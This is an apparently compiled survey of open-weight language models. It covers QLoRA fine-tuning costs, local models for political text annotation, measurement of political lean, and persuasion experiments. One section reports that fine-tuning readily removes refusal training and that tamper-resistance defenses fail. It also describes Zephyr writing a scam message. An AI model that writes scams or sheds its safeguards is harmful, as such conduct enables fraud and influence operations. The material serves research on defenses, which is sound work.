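Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench, roughly matched it on AlpacaEval and scored clearly lower on MMLU. This pattern makes sense because GPT-4, which judged the first two benchmarks, had also rated the answers that Zephyr learned from. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. MMLU has fixed answers, so the larger model benefited from its greater knowledge. Zephyr was also much weaker than the closed models at mathematics and programming. Distillation had made it good at answering in the way users like without giving it the knowledge of a larger model.

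The team deliberately left safety aside, and none of these tests measured it. In one of their examples, the finished model was asked for a scam text message and wrote one telling the recipient that they had won a phone and should reply with bank details. It then added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. Llama 2-Chat had learned to refuse a similar request. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding adversarial requests to the DPO data would probably help, but left that to future work.

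### Fine-tuning on one home card

Few people have 16 A100s, and the main obstacle to fine-tuning at home is memory. For every weight, ordinary fine-tuning stores the weight itself, the direction in which to change it, and running averages that set the size of the change. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, requires more than 780 GB. That is about 12 bytes per weight, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 84 GB, far more than the 32 GB of the largest gaming card.

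Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suspected that the change fine-tuning makes to a grid of weights can be described with far fewer numbers than the grid contains. For a grid W with d rows and k columns, their method trains two thin grids, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16.

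trained weights per grid = r × (d + k)

A typical grid in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 measures 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, its adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in the original. Each of the model's 32 layers has four such grids and three larger ones of 4,096 by 11,008. Adapters for all seven contain 624,640 weights per layer and about 20 million in total, which is 0.3 percent of the model and fits into a 40-megabyte file. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, the user can keep several adapters and switch between them.

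LoRA still has to hold the frozen weights in memory, which takes 14 GB for this model at 16 bits. QLoRA stores them in 4 bits. The software converts each grid of weights back to 16 bits when the calculation reaches it, but updates only the adapters. QLoRA places its sixteen values closer together near zero, where most weights lie, rather than spacing them evenly like the values described earlier. It also quantizes the step sizes, which cuts the memory they need from half a bit per weight to about an eighth. If GPU memory runs short briefly, QLoRA moves the running averages kept for the adapters to the computer's ordinary memory until the next update needs them. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit fine-tuning. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB professional card in 24 hours, and their second-best model took less than 12 hours on a consumer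 GPU.

In *AQLoRA* (2026), ordinary LoRA needed 19.1 gibibytes (GiB, about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte) of memory to tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, while QLoRA needed 10.0 and came within 0.2 points of its accuracy. Tuning a model with 14 billion parameters took 12.4 GiB, which fits on a 16 GB card. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B to write reports on faults in rotating machines, using 498 examples and about 8 GB of memory.

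The Zephyr team did not use adapters but expected them to give similar results. Adapters would also suit DPO, because switching them off gives the frozen copy's probabilities without loading a second model. If a gaming card runs at perhaps a third of an A100's speed, it could do Zephyr's training in four to eight days.

### What a few dollars of tuning can achieve

In *Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024), Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues at the University of Washington and New York University tested whether cheaply fine-tuned open-weight models could replace a leading closed one. They rented a T4, an old data-center card with 16 GB of memory, for $0.32 an hour and used QLoRA to tune three such models, each with 7 billion parameters, for three tasks: matching names in public records, checking claims about climate change and summarizing conversations between doctors and patients.

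For the climate task, the models trained on 4,298 claims, each paired with a piece of evidence and a label for whether the evidence supported it. Tuning Llama 2-Chat took about 11 hours, cost $3.49 and raised its accuracy from 25 to 74 percent. Mistral's assistant improved from 62 to 75 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, scored 72 percent. Checking the 1,535 test claims cost about 30 cents with a tuned model and $2.60 with GPT-4 Turbo, though the tuned models took three times as long.

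A lead of three points on a test of this size could be partly luck. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo was given at most three examples, while the small models were tuned on thousands. OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-4 Turbo only in an experimental program. Still, somebody who needs one narrow job done many times will care more about the result than about whether the comparison was fair. The tuned models did worse on tests for bias. In a test of recognizing toxic comments about men and women, Mistral's accuracy for its worst group was 49 percent after tuning, against 69 percent for GPT-4 Turbo with three examples.

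Wolfe and colleagues found that tuning Llama 2 for one task did not harm its performance on others. Later work suggests that this depends on the model and the data. In *BQ-LoRA* (2026), tuning the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B with QLoRA on a general instruction dataset cut its score on a test of following precise instructions from 54 to 43. Newer assistants have already had careful training, so tuning them on a crude dataset can do more damage.

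The nearest equivalent from late 2026 is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), which used LoRA to tune Qwen3.8 27B on 500 labeled examples for each of 13 classification tasks. The tuned model was 3.7 points more accurate than a specialized classification model with fixed weights. An automatic search had used the same 500 examples to improve the questions given to the specialized model. Tuning took about an hour per task on an H100, a data-center chip, and needed 56 GiB of memory because the base model was kept at 16 bits. QLoRA would store the base model at 4 bits, which takes about 15 GB, so tuning should be possible on a gaming card with a lot of memory. But the automatic search cost $1.66 and took 11 minutes, so many users will decide that 3.7 points are not worth the training.

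Fine-tuning seems to help most when the categories are unusual and examples are plentiful. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), small models tuned for the task beat much larger untuned ones, including two Claude models, at sorting Reddit users' replies to misinformation. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), Meher tuned a classifier with only 149 million parameters on 170,623 terrorist incidents. It did about as well as a specialist model on bombings and kidnappings, but fell behind mainly on rare events such as hijackings, which had only 613 training examples.

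For general work, newer small models may need no tuning. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that the untuned 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 matched GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from the previous year, on 30 tasks that required using software tools. Each successful task cost about a fifteenth as much with Gemma running on a desktop computer.

Even training a base model has become affordable at the smallest sizes. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on up to 96 RTX 5090 gaming cards at once. The training took 22,514 GPU hours and cost less than $6,900 at rental prices. The model performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024. By the same accounting, the slightly larger Llama 3.2 3B cost Meta more than $1.5 million. A university laboratory can now make its own small base model and know exactly what data went into it, but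 anyone who wants a strong assistant will still start from a company's weights.

### Safety training does not survive well

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) described this practice as newly accessible and popular. CopyCop, a Russian influence network, has run models altered in this way. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that users can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, since even training on ordinary, harmless datasets can do so, though to a lesser extent. For example, a researcher who tunes a model to classify speeches may make it less cautious without noticing.

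A likely reason is that safety training changes how a model responds much more than what it knows. The model's abilities come from the base model's long training, and the refusals are a small change made afterward. Researchers have tried to make the refusals harder to remove, with disappointing results. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such defenses often report that the defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning. When outsiders tested them, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

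### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. A list of keywords picked out suspicious documents. One version of the filter dropped all of them, about 8 percent of the collection. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

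The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial training on 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with the usual safeguards could resist. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Adding a defense that disrupts the model's processing of such information helped, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack the team tried.

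Filtering also produces only one model, which lacks the filtered knowledge, so a company that wants to sell virology skills to vaccine makers while withholding them from the public has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the consultancy AE Studio and at Anthropic with an independent colleague, tests a way to get both models from one training run. The method adds small blocks of weights to each layer of a model, one block for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology block learns from all of them, while the shared weights learn from only some. On general text, the shared weights always learn, and a random block is occasionally switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology block afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge of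 virology.

Each score reflects how much ordinary training would produce a model equally good at predicting a given kind of text, with 1 meaning as good as a normal model. In a trial on children's stories, with topics standing in for dangerous subjects, the model scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. Its score on one deleted topic fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Tests with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics gave similar results, and covering five combinations of subjects took a fifth of the computing that filtering would have needed. The method also coped better with careless labeling. When half the training data had no labels, it scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which let the unlabeled documents through. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters,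 the gap between scores on kept and deleted subjects widened.

The developer would delete the sensitive blocks before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. There is less evidence for that use than for filtering. Roland and colleagues tested resistance with about half a million tokens of hostile training, one six-hundredth of the amount in O'Brien's experiments, and they expected a more determined attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They did only one run at each of the larger model sizes. They also do not know whether the separation would remain after the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

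In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) proposed publishing the sensitive abilities in scrambled form. Their models work normally as downloaded, but a secret key rearranges about 5 percent of the weights and unlocks further skills. In experiments with models of up to 650 million parameters, only the unlocked model learned Spanish. A smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies, and the public version could recall none of them. The researchers report that the lock resists fine-tuning and holds when part of the key leaks. But if the whole key leaked, as the weights of the first LLaMA did, the developer could not change the lock on copies already downloaded.

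All of these methods depend on separating dangerous material from the rest, and Roland and colleagues concede that this may be impossible where harmful and useful abilities overlap. A developer can leave out advanced virology because few users need it, but political deception draws on the same skills as speechwriting, journalism and translation. A model without the skills to write propaganda would be of little use for other writing.

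## Local models as tools for analyzing political texts

Political scientists mostly use language models to analyze texts. They study thousands of speeches, manifestos, news reports and politicians' posts, and someone has to classify these texts before they can count anything. They may want to know whether a tweet supports or opposes a policy (its stance), which topic a speech deals with, whether a message is uncivil, or how far left a party stands on taxes. Research assistants traditionally answered such questions using a codebook, a set of written definitions and examples that a model can also use.

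### Labeling a sentence and checking the label

For one of the tasks in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models code how close climate change seems in speeches to the European Parliament. The coder decides whether a sentence mentions an environmental impact, then whether the impact is specific or universal and, if specific, whether it seems near or distant.

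To label an invented sentence such as "Last August the floods carried away forty houses in my home town", the software first sends it to the model with a definition of environmental impacts and an instruction to answer 1 if the sentence fits the definition or 0 if it doesn't. The model returns 1. A second prompt offers the choice between "specific" and "universal", and the model returns "specific" because the sentence describes one flood in one place. A third offers "proximate" and "distant", and the model returns "proximate" because the speaker is talking about home and last summer. The software saves the three labels and moves on to the next sentence.

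To find out how good the labels are, researchers compare them with labels that people gave to the same texts. The share of matching labels can mislead when one label is rare. In the climate task, 89 percent of the sentences mentioned no impact, so a model that always answered 0 would be right 89 percent of the time. Suppose a better model produces these results on 1,000 sentences:

| | Model: impact | Model: no impact | Total |
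|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: impact | 80 | 28 | 108 |
| Humans: no impact | 40 | 852 | 892 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The model agrees with the humans on 932 sentences, or 93.2 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that would arise by chance if both sides handed out their labels at random, but as often as they did here:

chance agreement = 0.108 × 0.120 + 0.892 × 0.880 = 0.798

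kappa = (0.932 − 0.798) ÷ (1 − 0.798) = 0.66

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the model that always answers 0 gets a kappa of 0. Many benchmarks instead use the F1 score, which combines precision (80 of the 120 sentences the model flagged were correct) with recall (it found 80 of the 108 it should have found):

F1 = 2 × 80 ÷ (2 × 80 + 40 + 28) = 0.70

For tasks with several labels, researchers usually calculate F1 for each label and average the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

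All these measures treat the human labels as correct. Three people coded each climate sentence and the majority label was used, but many projects have fewer annotators. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about the Israel-Gaza war, a model matched 87 percent of the labels given by a single trained annotator. Another annotator might have read the sarcastic posts differently, so the figure measures how well the model's labels match one person's.

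### Early results

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with people paid small amounts to label texts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

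Alizadeh and colleagues extended the comparison to open-weight models a few months later, in *Open-Source Large Language Models Outperform Crowd Workers and Approach ChatGPT*. ChatGPT still did best on most tasks, but models such as Google's FLAN also beat the crowd workers. In *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned open-weight models could match or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 given only instructions, though a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 outperformed the open-weight models. A modest number of hand-labeled texts helped more as training data than as examples in the prompt.

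*Chatbots are not reliable text annotators* compared ChatGPT and open-weight models with supervised classifiers, smaller programs trained on hand-labeled texts, which are harder to outperform than crowd workers. On simple yes-or-no questions about tweets from American news media, the classifiers consistently beat both ChatGPT and the open-weight models, whose performance varied a good deal from task to task. McLaren and colleagues still hold that small fine-tuned classifiers are better at many such tasks. The main advantage of a general model is that researchers can use it before anyone has labeled a training set.

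### Local and commercial models on 34 tasks

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of local and commercial models. It uses 34 tasks from political science papers and public datasets, including stance toward Donald Trump, incivility in tweets by members of Congress, types of protest and the topics of party platforms. Most tasks had 500 texts. Hilbig ran five local models on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory and four commercial models through their companies' APIs. The last column of the table gives the number of tasks on which each model had the highest F1 score.

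| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy (%) | Tasks led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | 0.668 | 77.7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | API | 0.660 | 77.5 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | laptop | 0.648 | 77.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | API | 0.647 | 77.2 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | laptop | 0.639 | 76.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | API | 0.632 | 74.8 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | laptop | 0.629 | 74.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | laptop | 0.608 | 74.9 | 2 |
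| Qwen3-30B-A3B | laptop | 0.593 | 74.4 | 0 |

Local models led on nine tasks. Their largest advantages were in identifying populist rhetoric in Italian manifestos, finding texts that played down the threat of COVID, and classifying American protests. They also came first in detecting toxic Spanish tweets and in telling criticism from policy proposals in Greek campaign speeches. When Hilbig picked the best local and the best commercial model for each task, the commercial one was ahead by 0.015 on average. That comparison overstates the performance of both, since nobody knows beforehand which model will do best. A researcher using one model for every task would score 0.020 lower with Gemma 4 31B than with Claude.

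The gap between commercial and local models depends mostly on how complicated the codebook is. On simple tasks, with short instructions and about two labels in actual use, the best commercial models averaged 0.740 and the best local ones 0.735. On the most complex tasks, with at least eight labels in use or several labels for each text, the commercial models averaged 0.605 and the local ones 0.555. One reason may be that Hilbig switched off reasoning in the local models but allowed GPT-5.5 a moderate amount. Turning on reasoning in the local models might narrow the gap, but would make the laptop much slower.

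Scores varied far more between tasks than between models. The best F1 score was 0.95 for stance toward the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, 0.56 for incivility in congressional tweets and 0.48 for sorting political texts into eight policy areas. In the incivility task, the best model classified 85 percent of the tweets correctly, but most tweets were civil and it did badly on those that weren't. For the harder tasks, whether any model is good enough matters more than whether to use a local one. Some scores may also be too high, because the models could have been trained on the public datasets, including the labels.

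The local models differed far more in speed than in accuracy. For 500 texts, Gemma 4 31B typically took 29 minutes and Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, took 7 minutes. Putting ten texts into one prompt made every local model faster, by 23 to 86 percent. This usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but it sometimes failed on most texts. Gemma 4 26B returned unusable answers for 72 percent of a set of Mexican information requests, and GPT-5.5 failed on 68 percent of the protest stories in a similar trial. With one text per prompt, only 95 of 147,825 answers were unusable.

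### Small choices with large effects

McLaren and colleagues tested the effect of changing one thing at a time. They ran six open-weight models, all quantized to 4 bits, on identical data-center hardware. Besides the climate sentences, the models rated how far speakers in the EU's Council of Ministers approved of a proposal, judged whether news articles were positive about the American economy, and sorted speeches from New Zealand's parliament into eight topics.

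A different model did best on each task: Llama 3.1 on approval, Qwen 3 on climate, DeepSeek R1 on the economy, and GPT OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on topics. GPT OSS and Qwen 3 had the highest averages, although GPT OSS, with 20 billion parameters, was the smallest of the six models. Both would fit on a 24 GB consumer GPU when quantized to 4 bits. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, had the lowest averages.

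Common advice about prompts also proved unreliable. Guides recommend adding labeled examples, telling the model it is an expert, or asking it to reason step by step. McLaren and colleagues found that each technique can help one model and harm another, or help a model on one task and harm it on another. The table gives some of the largest changes.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Task | F1 before | F1 after |
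|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples | DeepSeek R1 | climate | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Asked for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 | climate | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Asked for step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | economy | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Told the model it was an expert | Llama 3.1 | climate | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Performance fell slightly with examples for GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them. Changes this small may be partly due to chance, since the models ran with their default settings, which leave some randomness in the answers. A fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is too large for that randomness to explain.

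Model size didn't reliably predict performance either. The version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion. The researchers attributed this to the base models, since DeepSeek had built the 8-billion-parameter version on a Llama model and the other two on Qwen models. Ollama's names for the versions don't show which base model each one uses.

Because of these effects, a researcher who tries twenty prompts and reports only the one that supports a hypothesis can produce a spurious finding, perhaps without meaning to. McLaren and colleagues therefore recommend settling the codebook first, comparing models on a few hundred human-labeled texts, and keeping a separate set for a single final test. They also recommend publishing the exact model version, quantization, prompt and sampling settings. Users of a closed model can't report its quantization because the company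 doesn't disclose it.

Averaging over a long document makes the results steadier. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues had models summarize party manifestos and score the parties on six issues, including immigration and European integration. The scores typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert survey scores, and DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma models gave consistent results. The models also scored coalition agreements, for which no expert ratings exist, and the results fitted theories of coalition bargaining better than traditional hand-coding did. This is evidence against the objection that the models already knew from their training where well-known parties stand.

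### What a local model saves and what it costs

Saving money is a weak reason to use a local model. Hilbig's 16,425 labels would have cost $71 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano. At those rates, 100,000 tweets would cost about $430 or $24. Gemma 4 31B would label them for the price of the electricity, but would take four days on his laptop. If a research assistant earns $30 an hour, fourteen hours of installing software would use up the saving over GPT-5.5, and less than an hour would use up the saving over nano, which scored only 0.016 below Gemma. Saving money is a stronger reason for projects with millions of texts, or for someone who already has a gaming card and wants to try an idea without applying for a grant.

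Confidential data is a stronger reason to use a local model, as the British civic technology charity mySociety has found. Its website WriteToThem helps people contact their representatives and then surveys them about the experience. The survey asks people to leave out personal information, but enough of them include it that the charity won't send the answers to an outside company. According to mySociety's *Running open LLM models*, a staff member instead ran the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a laptop to write readable descriptions of groups of similar answers. The charity also uses a fine-tuned Llama model to help flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its site for freedom of information requests. The site publishes what people send through it, so a letter about somebody's own immigration case could expose private details.

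Getting llama.cpp to use the laptop's graphics chip on Windows required steps that the instructions didn't mention. Ollama, the easier program, didn't always recognize that a less common model could return structured data. OLMo 2 was slower than OpenAI's models and needed more detailed prompts. For tasks using public data, such as checking whether a sentence in a parliamentary debate should link to a particular Wikipedia page, mySociety rented a machine from Hugging Face for about 80 cents an hour. Running it for an hour a day would cost about $24 a month, and running it continuously would cost nearly $600. The same code works with either setup, so the charity can replace the model or the provider later.

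OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is open-source, and its training data is public. Researchers can therefore search the data for their test texts to find out whether the model was trained on the answers. Hilbig could not rule out that the models he tested had been.

A local model also can't change or disappear. Companies withdraw old models, and Hilbig warns that a model behind an API may behave differently from one month to the next under the same name. Whether this affects results depends on the work. When Benoit and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same models after three months, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the old ones, which is good enough for placing parties on a scale. They couldn't have repeated it if the models had been withdrawn. Somebody who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat the analysis in ten years, provided they also keep the prompts, the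 settings and a version of the software that still runs.

### Measuring a model's political lean

A frozen model makes the same errors every time, including any that come from a political lean. Researchers usually measure lean with a questionnaire. One such questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Studies with this test have repeatedly placed chatbots on the libertarian left.

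Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how far such results can be trusted. They gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and at three levels of quantization, with 300 combinations of wording and format for each model and level. Because they had the weights, they could read the probability of each of the four answers instead of recording a single choice. The larger models leaned toward the libertarian left. In Gemma 3 27B, about 70 percent of the preferred answers pointed that way, while 50 percent would be expected from a model that ignored the statements.

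A forced-choice test can make a model appear to have a political lean it doesn't have. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", regardless of the statement, scores 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end. Debevc and colleagues canceled out this effect by reversing the order of the answers and of their letter or number labels, then averaging the results. The test can also make a model that is only guessing look moderate. The smallest Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, scored near the center, but exactly half its answers pointed in each direction, as expected from guessing.

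The test format also affects results for models that do understand the statements. The language of the test often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering moved them an average of 0.33 points further left on the economic axis, though other settings changed at the same time. Quantization had little effect on the larger models, so a home user's 4-bit copy probably leans about as much as the original. A measured lean describes only a model's default, because the model will write opinions far from it when instructed to.

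Real political posts may test a model's political leanings better than a questionnaire from 2001. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?* (unrelated to the Reddit study of the same name), collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. They asked models from the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Qatar and Europe for their stance in multiple-choice questions and had them write replies and comments. Most models favored posts by American Democrats over those by Republicans and opposed more posts by Russia's ruling party than they supported. DictaLM, from Israel, never opposed anybody, which suggests a tendency to agree more than a political position.

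The written answers often differed from the multiple-choice ones. In 73 percent of 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B, the answers to at least four of the five multiple-choice questions agreed. The model's written reply took the same position in only 60 percent of those apparently stable cases. Some of the mismatches came from vague posts or cautious replies, and a few from errors by the model that classified the replies. Even so, a political lean measured by multiple choice is a poor predictor of what the same model will write.

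A model's origin is also a poor guide. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and three fine-tuned versions of it: Lapa, made for Ukrainian users; Saiga, for Russian users; and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute made for the Ukrainian language. For each of ten disputed subjects, such as whether Ukraine is a separate nation or has a "Nazi regime", each model divided 100 percent between the well-documented position and the Russian government's version. The table shows the average percentage given to the documented position when the researchers asked in Russian for a careful analysis.

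| Model | Intended users | Documented position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78 |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 | general | 70 |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5 |

Saiga, the model for Russian users, resisted Russian propaganda best, and Lapa, one of the two models for Ukrainian users, resisted it worst. Lapa scored below the four-model average by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training texts included more Russian-language rebuttals of these claims, while Lapa's contained little Russian material. This is a guess, since they did not inspect the training data.

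Ten subjects and two styles of question are too few for the exact figures to be very reliable. One answer is also another example of how a forced number can mislead. Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, then gave that position 35 percent. When asked the same thing in a conversational style, it gave 75 percent.

### Whether the lean distorts the labels

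A model can lean left and still correctly recognize that a tweet supports a tax cut, since labeling a view doesn't require sharing it. There is little direct evidence on whether the lean makes labels less accurate. Debevc and colleagues tested this indirectly by assigning models a political role and having them label texts. When the models were detecting hate speech, the role mattered less than the size of the model and the group under attack. When they were judging whether 30 debate topics were worded positively or negatively toward their subject, ideological roles lowered accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist role lowered it by less than 3. Strong political instructions can therefore make labels less accurate, but the study doesn't show that a model's milder default lean does so, and the researchers have yet to compare the two directly.

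A better-documented distortion is the shift of strong political stances toward neutral, which *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found in all three models it tested on six labeling tasks. Some models also avoided labels such as "hateful", while others used them too often. The training that turns a base model into an assistant may cause the shift toward neutral. When Osman and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions, the share of neutral answers about the politicians' posts rose from 3 to 22 percent for Gemma and from 0 to 11 percent for Llama. However, those answers concerned the models' own stances, so the link to labeling is only plausible.

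The effect of such errors on a study depends on which texts the model gets wrong. Suppose 40 percent of party A's tweets and 30 percent of party B's are hostile. A model that misses a quarter of the hostile tweets from both parties will report 30 and 22.5 percent. The difference shrinks, but party A still appears more hostile. A second model that misses a quarter of party A's hostile tweets and none of party B's will report 30 percent for each. With equal numbers of tweets from each party, the second model is right 95 percent of the time and the first 91 percent, so the more accurate model leads to the wrong conclusion.

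A researcher can catch this by checking the errors separately for each party, but that takes more hand-labeled texts than the 100 to 300 Hilbig suggests for choosing a model. With 300 tweets split evenly between the parties, about 60 of party A's would be hostile, so an estimated miss rate of 25 percent would have a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points. Errors can also spread if the labels are used to train another program. The Reddit study used a model's labels to train a faster classifier for the full collection, and *Whose Side Are You On?* warns that any political bias in those labels could carry over to every post the classifier sorts.

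## Experiments on political persuasion with small open models

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people how much they agree with a political statement, give some of them an argument for it, and compare their later answers with those of people who weren't given one. A model small enough to run on a home computer can change political opinions by this measure. In an experiment with almost 77,000 British adults, a conversation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised agreement by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 9 points when a second model chose its replies. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o raised it by 8.6 points. But much of such an effect fades within weeks, and outside an experiment a campaign must first get voters' attention.

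### Short messages from models of many sizes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, compared 24 models on short written arguments. Two were closed, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The other 22, including Llama 2, had open weights and between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned every open base model on the same 10,000 general instructions so that differences in assistant training would not distort the comparison. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on American issues, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening the border. The 25,982 American participants each read one message, or none if they were in the control group, and rated their support for the position from 0 to 100.

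A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

change in effect = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × 0.69 = 0.87 points of persuasion, whether it grows from 7 to 14 billion parameters or from 70 to 140 billion. Going from 7 to 70 billion adds 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 requires 700 billion. At 4.5 bits per weight, the three models would need about 4, 39 and 394 GB of memory, so a home user who runs the smallest gives up a few points of persuasion but needs only a small fraction of the memory.

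Even this formula may exaggerate the advantage of large models. It implies a gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the two closed models. Yet when they directly compared the models' 200-word arguments, Qwen1.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was not significantly less persuasive than either closed model. The apparent advantage of size seems to come largely from the smallest models, which often failed at the task. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasion. The closed models already had perfect scores on these checks, so making them larger could not improve them in this respect.

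### Conversations with 19 models

A model can show more of its abilities in a conversation, because it has to answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated some statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, explained their opinion, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the same statements again. The 707 positions covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration and were balanced between left and right.

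Participants had to stay for only two turns to earn their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

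The researchers varied several things at once and assigned participants to the combinations at random, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Developer's later training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model | Llama models with and without one | 2.3 |
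| Fine-tuning | Llama models with and without persuasive examples | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Prompt | "give facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalization | with and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

The effect of size is clearest among the open-weight models, because the researchers trained them all for conversation on the same UltraChat examples. In the first of three rounds of experiments, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B moved them by 5.2 points, and Llama 3.1 405B, which used about fifty times as much training compute as the 8B model, moved them by 8.7. In the second round, the gap between the two Llama models was only 1.7 points.

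Among closed models, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, had an effect of 10.5. An earlier version of GPT-4o had an effect 3.5 points smaller than the March 2025 version. The two are thought to be the same size, so the difference must come from how OpenAI trained the later one. It is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training compute. OpenAI had not announced any aim of making the model more persuasive, and a developer could make an open-weight model more persuasive by accident.

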